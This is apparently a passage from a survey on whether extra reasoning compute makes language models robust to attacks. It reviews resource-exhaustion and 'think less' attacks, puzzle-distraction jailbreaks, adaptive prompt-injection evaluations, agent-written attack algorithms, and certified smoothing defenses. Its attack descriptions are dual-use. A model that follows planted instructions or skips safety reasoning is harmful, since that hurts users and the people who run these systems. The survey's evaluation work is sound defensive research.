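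A higher reasoning setting therefore protects the model only if the model uses the extra compute. Zaremba and colleagues checked whether their other attacks had also worked by shortening the reasoning. In most cases the amount of compute hardly changed, and in some it increased. Evaluators should make the same check for every attack, since PGD made multi-exit networks stop earlier even though it wasn't designed to.

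An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can make skipped reasoning harder to detect. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes open-weight models that skip their reasoning when a hidden trigger appears in the input but reason normally otherwise. Tests without the trigger would not reveal the skipping.

Interrupting a model's reasoning can cause denial of service instead of an unsafe answer. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) examines attacks that leave DeepSeek-R1 without a final answer.

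### Making it think more

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated problems in text that a model retrieves to answer a user's question. The model solves the planted problem in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user as usual. The user sees nothing wrong, but whoever runs the application pays for the extra tokens.

The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy, without and with the attack. FreshQA contains factual questions, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages. Each test used 100 questions.

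| Model | FreshQA, tokens | FreshQA, accuracy | SQuAD, tokens | SQuAD, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 / 7,150 | 91% / 95% | 160 / 7,440 | 100% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 / 3,190 | 89% / 87% | 220 / 4,450 | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 / 3,610 | 84% / 80% | 150 / 2,940 | 100% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 / 5,820 | 76% / 72% | 160 / 6,120 | 97% / 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 / 1,710 | 78% / 83% | 140 / 2,870 | 97% / 98% |

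The largest increase, 46-fold for o1 on SQuAD, is mostly due to how little o1 normally reasons about those questions. The attack added about 7,000 tokens on both SQuAD and FreshQA, but the increase on FreshQA was only 13-fold. Evaluators should therefore report the added tokens as well as the multiple. The changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues also planted problems in files that coding agents read. In the worst case for each agent, reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 2.8 for Claude Code, 4.3 for Codex and 12.7 for OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6. All the agents' programs still passed their tests.

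Newer models used more reasoning tokens under attack. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Newer models may also reason longer about ordinary questions, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean they are easier to slow down.

The attacker can also be the user. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause very long reasoning. Measuring the length directly would have slowed the search, because the most successful prompts take longest to run, so they trained a small network that predicts the length from the target model's internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds. Across the reasoning models tested, the prompts produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, and six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary requests.

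Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb against o1 and found that it increased the reasoning only from about 920 tokens to 1,100. But they were looking for attacks that still let the model answer the user's question correctly, which ReasoningBomb doesn't try to do. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker who writes the whole prompt could achieve.

An agent's tools can also cause the extra work. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified tools so that agents called them repeatedly, writing a long output each time, before getting the result they needed. Llama-3.3-70B's average output on one benchmark rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens. It still completed the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with 98.1% with the unmodified tools.

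These three studies show that attackers can make models use much more compute, but not that the extra reasoning makes a model more likely to obey a harmful request.

### When longer reasoning doesn't protect

Zaremba and colleagues found a link between unusually long reasoning and successful attacks, which they call "nerd sniping". At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases that used the most compute than in the median case. Long reasoning had reduced the average attack success rate, but the model sometimes seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

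The average attack success rate can fall even if longer reasoning makes some inputs easier to attack. The two invented cases below show attack success rates, and in both, the difficult inputs also produce the longest chains of thought.

| Inputs | Case A, short reasoning | Case A, long reasoning | Case B, short reasoning | Case B, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (95%) | 20% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
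| Difficult (5%) | 70% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 22.5% | 3.5% | 19.5% | 3.5% |

With long reasoning, both cases look exactly like nerd sniping, because the attack succeeds on half of the longest runs and almost never on the median run. In case A, longer reasoning helps on every input, but the difficult inputs are still harder to defend. In case B, longer reasoning makes the difficult inputs five times as easy to attack. In either case, an attacker who can choose the input will choose a difficult one.

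The observation is therefore only a correlation. Difficulty may cause both the long reasoning and the failure, or a partly successful attack may lengthen the reasoning by making the model go back and forth. To find out whether longer reasoning causes failures, an evaluator has to run the same attacked inputs many times at several reasoning lengths and compare the results input by input.

Other studies have the same limitation. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that harmful answers followed longer reasoning than safe ones, but complying takes more planning than refusing, which could explain the difference. *D-REX* (2025) found that models that generally wrote longer chains were easier to jailbreak, but found no consistent trend when comparing shorter and longer chains from the same model.

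*Thought-Transfer* (2026) varied the reasoning budget directly in models trained on poisoned data. An attack that plants false concepts became 12% less successful as the budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then recovered at 4,096 tokens and above. Another attack, which inserts advertisements, succeeded about 80% of the time at every budget. So more reasoning can bring an error back, at least when the model learned the error in training.

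An attacker can also cause unproductive reasoning on purpose. Zaremba and colleagues' AI attacker sometimes found a "distraction attack" that made the model use an unusually large amount of compute on matters unrelated to its rules.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) developed this idea into a jailbreak that makes the model reason at length about a harmless puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before it responds to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100% against Grok 3 Mini, and 94% against both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. This is a loss of robustness, however much compute the attack takes. The success rates show that a model can reason for a long time and still fail. They don't prove that length is the cause, because adding a puzzle also changes the prompt in other ways.

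### Minimum budgets

A minimum budget is the obvious defense against a "think less" attack. The provider can stop the model from ending its reasoning too early, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments. This ensures that the model uses a certain number of tokens, but doesn't control how it uses them. An attacker who knows about the minimum can give the model a puzzle to use up those tokens.

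*RAPO* (2026) measured the share of chain-of-thought tokens devoted to reasoning about safety. The share was higher when the model refused than when the jailbreak succeeded, and fell as the attacks became more complex. This is another correlation, but it suggests that evaluators should record what the reasoning is about as well as its length. Ri and colleagues found that forced extra reasoning rarely changed a decision to refuse, although they didn't study jailbreaks directly. None of these studies tests a minimum budget against an attacker who knows about it.

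### Caps

A cap enforced by the software limits the compute used for each response, whatever the attacker knows, while an instruction to be brief offers no such guarantee. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that asking for concise reasoning shortened responses by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics, but notes that this hasn't been proven robust to adaptive attacks. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes limits written into the prompt as inherently weak against deliberate attempts to lengthen the output.

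*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) shows that a model can use a lot of compute without using it well. The paper's attack makes a model reason endlessly once a trigger appears. Several methods meant to reduce overthinking failed to stop the attack, and every run continued to the hard limit of 4,000 tokens.

Even a hard cap can leave room for a lot of damage. In a simulation with a cap of 32,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues made 10% of the requests malicious. Those requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the system could serve. If a share $p$ of requests is malicious and each takes $r$ times as long as an ordinary one, their share of the computing time is

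$$\frac{pr}{pr + 1 - p}.$$

The simulated result corresponds to an $r$ of about 16. Lowering the cap until $r$ fell to 4 would reduce the attacker's share to 31%, but it would also cut off honest users' hardest questions.

An agent also needs a cap on its total tokens and tool calls across the whole task. Zhou and colleagues limited each response to 16,384 tokens, and their attack got around this by causing more responses.

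Shumailov and colleagues suggest returning an error when a model reaches the cap. This limits compute but lets an attacker block answers to honest users by planting a long problem in a web page. If the provider instead forces an answer from unfinished reasoning, the model may not have reached the reasoning that would have protected it. An evaluator should test attacks at the cap and count errors separately from unsafe answers.

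Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the compute budget from the user's question alone, so that retrieved text can't raise it. This could help against problems planted in that text, but not against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

### Alerts and filters

Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a "think less" attack by flagging unusually short reasoning. The puzzle jailbreak would easily pass such a monitor. An alert for unusually long reasoning is more useful against attacks that waste compute. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but then each request wastes less compute.

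A good threshold is hard to choose because normal token use varies between tasks. Without any attack, o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens per question on SQuAD and 1,300 on a set of murder mysteries. A threshold high enough for the mysteries would allow an eightfold increase on SQuAD, so the provider needs different thresholds for different tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs repeatedly avoid the early exits. An attacker can weaken this defense by spreading requests over many accounts, as Liu and colleagues assume in their threat model.

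Detectors that examine the text have done badly. ReasoningBomb's prompts got past a combined check of input and output 98.4% of the time. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source guardrails against OverThink, and none flagged it.

Removing suspicious text can also stop an attack from lengthening a model's reasoning but leave the model less accurate. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the retrieved text before the model read it. When the attack used planted problems written to fit the surrounding text, filtering brought reasoning below its normal length, but accuracy was 30%, compared with 60% without an attack. Paraphrasing the text left accuracy at 40% and reasoning at 1.5 times its normal length. The test was probably very small, since all its accuracy figures are multiples of ten.

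A defense that shortens reasoning can do similar harm by removing steps that the model needs. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents a defense that monitors the model's attention for signs of runaway reasoning. Because of this risk, the paper measures both how well the defense suppresses attacks and how much useful reflection it preserves.

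## Giving the attacker enough effort

An attack can fail because the evaluator stopped it too early. This is a particular risk with test-time defenses. If a defense uses ten times as much compute per answer, an attacker with a fixed compute budget can make only a tenth as many queries.

### How a fixed budget flatters an expensive defense

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, however long the model reasons. Longer reasoning then gives no protection. But an evaluator who allows one million reasoning tokens per target would get these results:

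| Reasoning per answer | Tries within the budget | Targets broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | 63% |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 | 9.6% |

Allowing the same number of tries at every setting removes the false trend, but the test then takes 100 times as much compute at the longest setting as at the shortest. An evaluator without enough compute should test a smaller random sample of targets instead of shortening the attack, which would make the measured success rate too low. The smaller sample only makes the rate less precise.

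Whether the cost of an attack also helps protect a system depends partly on who pays. Someone who jailbreaks a paid service pays for the model's reasoning, but in a prompt injection the victim usually does. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of compute, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much it costs to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in a day.

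### Plotting success against attacker compute

To compare reasoning lengths, an evaluator can plot the share of targets broken against the attacker's compute, with a separate curve for each length. The attacker's compute should include the tokens used by the attacker's own models and those the target model writes in response. Each curve should continue until it levels off.

If longer reasoning only makes queries more expensive, the curves will be further to the right for longer reasoning, but they will coincide when plotted against the number of tries. The evaluator should therefore draw both graphs. Let $Q(D)$ be the number of tries needed to break half the targets when the model reasons for $D$ tokens. The attack then uses about $D \cdot Q(D)$ of the target's tokens. Two invented cases show the difference:

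| Reasoning per answer | Same tries needed | Attacker's total | More tries needed | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 0.1 million | 100 | 0.1 million |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | 1 million | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 100 | 10 million | 10,000 | 1 billion |

Only the second case shows a real gain in robustness, and even there the defender's model has to reason longer on every ordinary request. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per request adds 9 billion tokens over a million requests, while the attacker needs about 10 million more. The tradeoff is much better in cryptography, where each bit added to a secret key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user.

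Zaremba and colleagues found that, on tasks with clear rules, attack success tended to zero as the defender's resources grew, for any fixed amount of attacker resources. This doesn't show how much more an attacker would need to offset an increase in the defender's resources. If success depended only on the ratio of the attacker's resources to the defender's, it would also tend to zero for a fixed attacker, but an attacker who doubled their resources whenever the defender did would keep the same success rate.

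Their human testers needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, which gives a rough measure of $Q(D)$. If the highest level used more than twice the compute of the lowest, the defender's compute grew faster than the number of attempts.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack, each of which proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the best candidates and tries again:

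| Attack | How it improves the text | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Estimates which tokens to swap | Used on one defense |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacker model on its own results | 32 sessions of five rounds per example at each training stage |
| Search | One language model rewrites earlier candidates and another scores them | Up to 800 queries |
| People | Competitors watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise | Over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes |

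For each defense, they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The table leaves out MELON and DataSentinel, which rely on a secret and also failed. The first six defenses protected agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
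|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 5% | 96% |
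| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | – | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | – | 98% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but agents using it completed only 39% of their tasks when there was no attack, compared with 74% for undefended agents.

A fixed attack's failure gave almost no evidence that a model was robust. The fixed attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. Half of those successes took 58 queries or fewer. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so Nasr and colleagues suggest running several searches in parallel instead of one long one.

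An attacker that tries harder can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one test, the attacker model learned to repeat a string many times because this made the target likely to echo it, which raised the score but gave little evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all the reported attacks by hand for this kind of error.

The study gives strong reasons to distrust weak tests of language models. It doesn't show whether additional inference compute makes a model more robust, because none of the 12 defenses relied on long reasoning.

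### Why people still beat the algorithms

In vision, simple gradient attacks such as PGD break defenses far more effectively than a person editing pixels could. The human expert works out how to attack the defense and writes the code. Nasr and colleagues argue that language models are more like ordinary computer systems, where the best attacks still depend on human ingenuity. GCG, a standard gradient attack on text, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries) to optimize 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still consider such attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text.

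One study compared human attackers with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, but this comparison favors people because up to several hundred of them tried each one while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An evaluator who hires one or two testers shouldn't expect to match the results of a large competition.

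The competition also included models with and without extended thinking. The table shows the share of submitted attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defense. The thinking version could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens.

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, first task | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Office work, second task | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Workplace chat, first task | 9.3% | 4.7% |
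| Workplace chat, second task | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Travel booking | 2.9% | 12.8% |

Thinking helped on two tasks and hurt on three, but these rates are a poor measure of robustness. Competitors earned more points for shorter attacks, so many kept submitting after their first success. Different people may also have attacked each version. The number of attempts before the first success would be a better measure.

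### Attackers that reason

The attacker can use more inference compute too. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, built an attacker that reasons about its earlier attempts:

1. A language model writes 16 prompts from a set of written instructions.
2. The attack measures how likely each prompt makes the target to begin a compliant answer.
3. A second model compares the prompts and explains why some worked better.
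4. A third uses the explanation to revise the instructions.
5. The attack keeps the 32 best sets of instructions and returns to an earlier one if the newest don't help.

The method runs for 15 rounds, using 240 queries and about 1,900 calculations of the target's probabilities per request. The extra computation made up for a weaker attacker model. With Vicuna-13B as the attacker, the method succeeded on 64% of requests against Llama-3-8B. PAIR, an older method in which a model revises its prompt after each refusal, succeeded on 20% with Vicuna and 66% with the stronger Mixtral.

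OpenAI's o1-preview doesn't reveal token probabilities, so Sabbaghi and colleagues optimized prompts on three open models and sent all the prompts to o1-preview. The attack succeeded on 56% of 50 requests, compared with 16% for PAIR. When they sent only the best prompt from one open model, it succeeded on 10% to 14%. Much of the gain may have come from trying more prompts, but a real attacker can do that too. Zaremba and colleagues had limited their AI attacker to 25 attempts.

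Stopping after three rounds would have missed many successes. Against Llama-2-7B, 37% of the method's successful jailbreaks came after the third round, compared with 11% of PAIR's. Against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist jailbreaks, the method's share was 57%.

Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that people who propose extra compute as a defense overlook what attackers can do with it. Their results support this, but they didn't vary how long o1-preview reasoned, so their results can't show whether the attacker or the defender gains more from each additional token.

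### Agents that build the attack

If software could design adaptive attacks, an evaluator could run many more of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break defenses for image classifiers without help. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within the budget. It breaks the defense if the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

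The best combination of agents broke 87% of 24 defenses from a self-study course, but only 37% of 51 real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, up from 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) show in an earlier preprint of the paper where a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent got stuck. Of the 51 real defenses, the agent got 31 to run correctly and made 22 of them differentiable. A one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. The agent never found a way around masked gradients. Old software was another obstacle, since no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a programming library. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a developer could easily have tried one before publishing.

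Newer agents can design better attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 existing gradient attacks on language models and asked them to write improved versions, each with the same compute budget. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI designed to filter harmful messages. The attacks try to make it skip its reasoning and approve a harmful message. On 40 new requests, the best existing algorithm succeeded 48% of the time and the best agent-written one 80%.

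The agents also developed algorithms that forced three unrelated models to produce random strings. The best of these algorithms succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign-70B, while the best existing algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known techniques. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated. *Claudini* argues that automated attack research should now be the minimum standard for testing a defense. But its methods need the model's weights, and agents that started without the library of existing attacks did much worse.

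These results also show that reporting the attacker's compute isn't enough. Against the safeguard model, the same compute produced a success rate of 48% or 80% depending on the algorithm.

### When an adaptive attack adds little

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten prompt injection defenses on five models with an automated attacker that sees only the agent's behavior, and finds that fixed attacks often make defenses look better than they are. But an automated attacker can also fail to improve on fixed attacks. *APEX* (2026) presents a defense for agents and reports that no attack succeeded on two benchmarks. On a third, the researchers tried AutoDojo's attacker with one model, found it hardly better than the original attacks, and left this test out of their adaptive results. They were right not to count a weak attack's failure as evidence of robustness, but the defense still needs a stronger test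 on that benchmark.

*AgentDyn* (2026) concludes from a similar failure that attacks in general now lag behind defenses. Its handmade adaptive attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Nasr and colleagues' search had broken an undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, although on different tasks. The rates in *AgentDyn* may therefore be low because its attacks adapted little to each model.

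### Training a reasoning model to ignore the attack

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested two defenses on five open reasoning models. They used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker for each model and defense. Against undefended models, the attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time in both prompt injection and jailbreaking, so writing a chain of thought gave the models almost no protection by itself against a trained attacker.

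Activation consistency training works on the model's internal state just before it begins to reason. Each training example consists of a clean prompt $p$ and a version $p'$ that contains an attack. Both end with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p')[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(p)[\ell,t]\big\|^2 ,$$

where $h[\ell,t]$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and shared token $t$, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the new ones. The trained model should then treat the attacked prompt as if it were the clean one. The alternative, output consistency training, teaches the model to write the same reasoning and answer for both.

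On GPT-OSS-20B, testing with fixed attacks gave the wrong ranking of output training and activation training. On one set of fixed injections, the attack success rate was 4.4% with output training and 29.6% with activation training. Against trained attackers, it was 57.4% with output training and 37.0% with activation training. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither withstood the trained attacker.

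Activation training worked better against jailbreaks, reducing the trained attacker's success rate to nearly zero on three of the five models. A defended model still refused when Shah and colleagues replaced its chain of thought with one in which the original model had decided to comply. The defended model therefore doesn't need to reason its way to a refusal, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that a model's decision is often predictable before it writes any reasoning.

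### Training a model to reason about the user's task

Reasoning has a more direct role in RETA, the defense presented in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026). Before each tool call, the model checks whether the retrieved text is meant to redirect it and whether the planned call follows from the user's request. He and colleagues train the model on successful injections from an attacker rewarded for finding new strategies, so that it learns to resist more than one kind of attack.

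They tested RETA with six adaptive attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Defense | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.8% |

These attacks took a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues tested them on 40 cases per model instead of the 420 they used for fixed attacks. The strongest attack on the Qwen model succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases, so its true success rate could be as high as about 20%. The average success rate across the six attacks also understates what an attacker could achieve by trying all of them. The six attacks succeeded 7 times in total, so trying all of them would have broken between 3 and 7 of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%.

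The results without a defense suggest that the attacks needed more effort. He and colleagues chose cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable, yet even without a defense, the adaptive attacks succeeded in less than a third of them on average. Nasr and colleagues' search broke two undefended models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, in every case. Some of the attacks may have failed because He and colleagues' smaller models couldn't carry out the attacker's task, but RETA's true success rates are probably still higher than the table shows.

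He and colleagues also measured the effect of reasoning on Qwen3-4B by adding it to a simpler form of training. Under fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. Under an adaptive search, it fell from 40.0% to 27.5%, or from 16 of 40 cases to 11. Reasoning helped much less once the attacker adapted, and with so few cases the remaining benefit could be due to chance.

In some of RETA's failures, the model wrote that the planted instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. RETA's training scored the reasoning at each step and the outcome of the whole task, but didn't directly check that each action followed from the reasoning. He and colleagues suggest adding a reward for this consistency. The model also sometimes rejected data it needed for the user's request. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign.

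### Frontier models with and without extended thinking

Published attack success rates for leading models depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder reported that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so some targets were evidently much harder than others.

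The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in computer use with extended thinking also rose with more attempts, reaching 78.6% after 200. With one attempt, it was 17.8%, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

When a product has its own safeguards, it is hard to credit a low attack success rate to the model's reasoning. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 never succeeded when Anthropic's products scanned incoming data and blocked dangerous actions, but succeeded 3.7% of the time without these protections. Attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5, also without protections, succeeded less often, at 0.93%.

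A comparison of the same model with and without extended thinking is more informative. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates for a single attempt in computer use:

| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

Extended thinking lowered Sonnet 4.6's rate by about a sixth and barely changed Mythos Preview's. The two models' rates differ roughly thirtyfold with or without it, so nearly all of the gap must come from something else, such as their training.

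## Defenses with a proof and what their certificates cover

A defense that has withstood every attack tried so far may still fail against a better one. A few defenses provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated set can change the output for a given input. The certified accuracy of such a defense is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which it has a proof. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true value, while certified accuracy is a lower bound that new attacks can't reduce.

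### Randomized smoothing

The best-known certificate for large image classifiers takes a lot of computation on each input. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier $g$, built from any ordinary classifier $f$, as

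$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the top class would win at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $p = 0.9$ it is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is 0.64.

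The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what the defender knows. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how differently any classifier can treat them. Of all classifiers that give the top class a share $p$ before the shift, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share after the shift is

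$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 could reduce the top class's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and only a perturbation of size 0.64 could bring it down to 50%.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so the attacker may know its weights and use any method. It does assume that the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance, but the defender can draw new noise for every query.

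### What the copies buy

The defender can't compute $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from $n$ noisy copies, using a lower confidence bound. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the true share may be slightly below 100%. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is then $0.001^{1/n}$, which gives these radii:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
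| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

More inference compute increases proven robustness here, but slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies takes 100 times the computation and increases the radius by 55%. A larger $\sigma$ would also increase the radius, but noisier copies are harder to classify.

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics card. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to force the system to abstain by using a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$ to bring the vote close to a tie.

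The certified radii are also small. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, an attacker could change 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change all 150,528 color values of a standard ImageNet input by 8 steps, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12. A certified radius of 0.5 covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation only up to a size of about a third of a step. Certified accuracy at such radii therefore can't be compared directly with robust accuracy at 8/255.

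### Diffusion models with a proof

Smoothing works well only if the classifier can handle noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead placed a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, but didn't fully match their results.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser, without retraining it or the classifier. They certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for *Denoised Smoothing*. Part of the gain came from the diffusion model's training on many noise levels. A model trained this way denoised images better at $\sigma = 0.5$ than one trained only on that level, which raised a classifier's accuracy on the denoised images from 60.1% to 72.3%.

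The defense runs the diffusion model once on each noisy copy instead of removing the noise gradually, as is usual. Gradual denoising produces sharper images, but it adds fresh noise at each step and can invent details that belong to another class. On CIFAR-10, the defense denoised and classified 825 copies a second, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate took about two minutes.

DiffPure uses the same kind of network in the same order, but its measured robust accuracy fell when researchers attacked it with better gradients. The proof by Carlini and colleagues covers every perturbation within the radius, so it doesn't depend on finding the best attack.

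The proof also doesn't depend on why denoising helps. Nie and colleagues had expected DiffPure to bring attacked images back toward the clean originals. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found the opposite for a similar purifier on CIFAR-10, where purification increased the average $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image from 1.1 to 3.6. With smoothing, a denoiser that works badly reduces the votes for the correct class and shrinks the certified radius, but any certificate the defender still issues remains valid.

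The certified figures are lower than the measured ones. Li and colleagues measured 60.8% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, while Carlini and colleagues certified at most 36.4% at that radius. The two figures come from different systems, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the same accuracy. A better attack could lower the measured figure but not the certified one.

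Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used the diffusion model itself as the classifier. For each label, the model denoises the image at up to 1,000 noise levels and the method adds up the reconstruction errors, then picks the label with the smallest total. They proved a limit on how fast the output can change as the image changes, but this limit alone could never certify a radius above 0.39. Combined with smoothing, the method certified 70.7% of 512 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 65.5% for Carlini and colleagues' best version. It needed at least 100 million runs of the diffusion network per image.

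### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the classifier that receives the denoiser's output. A diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so its output differs somewhat from a natural image. They searched for noise that made these errors most harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

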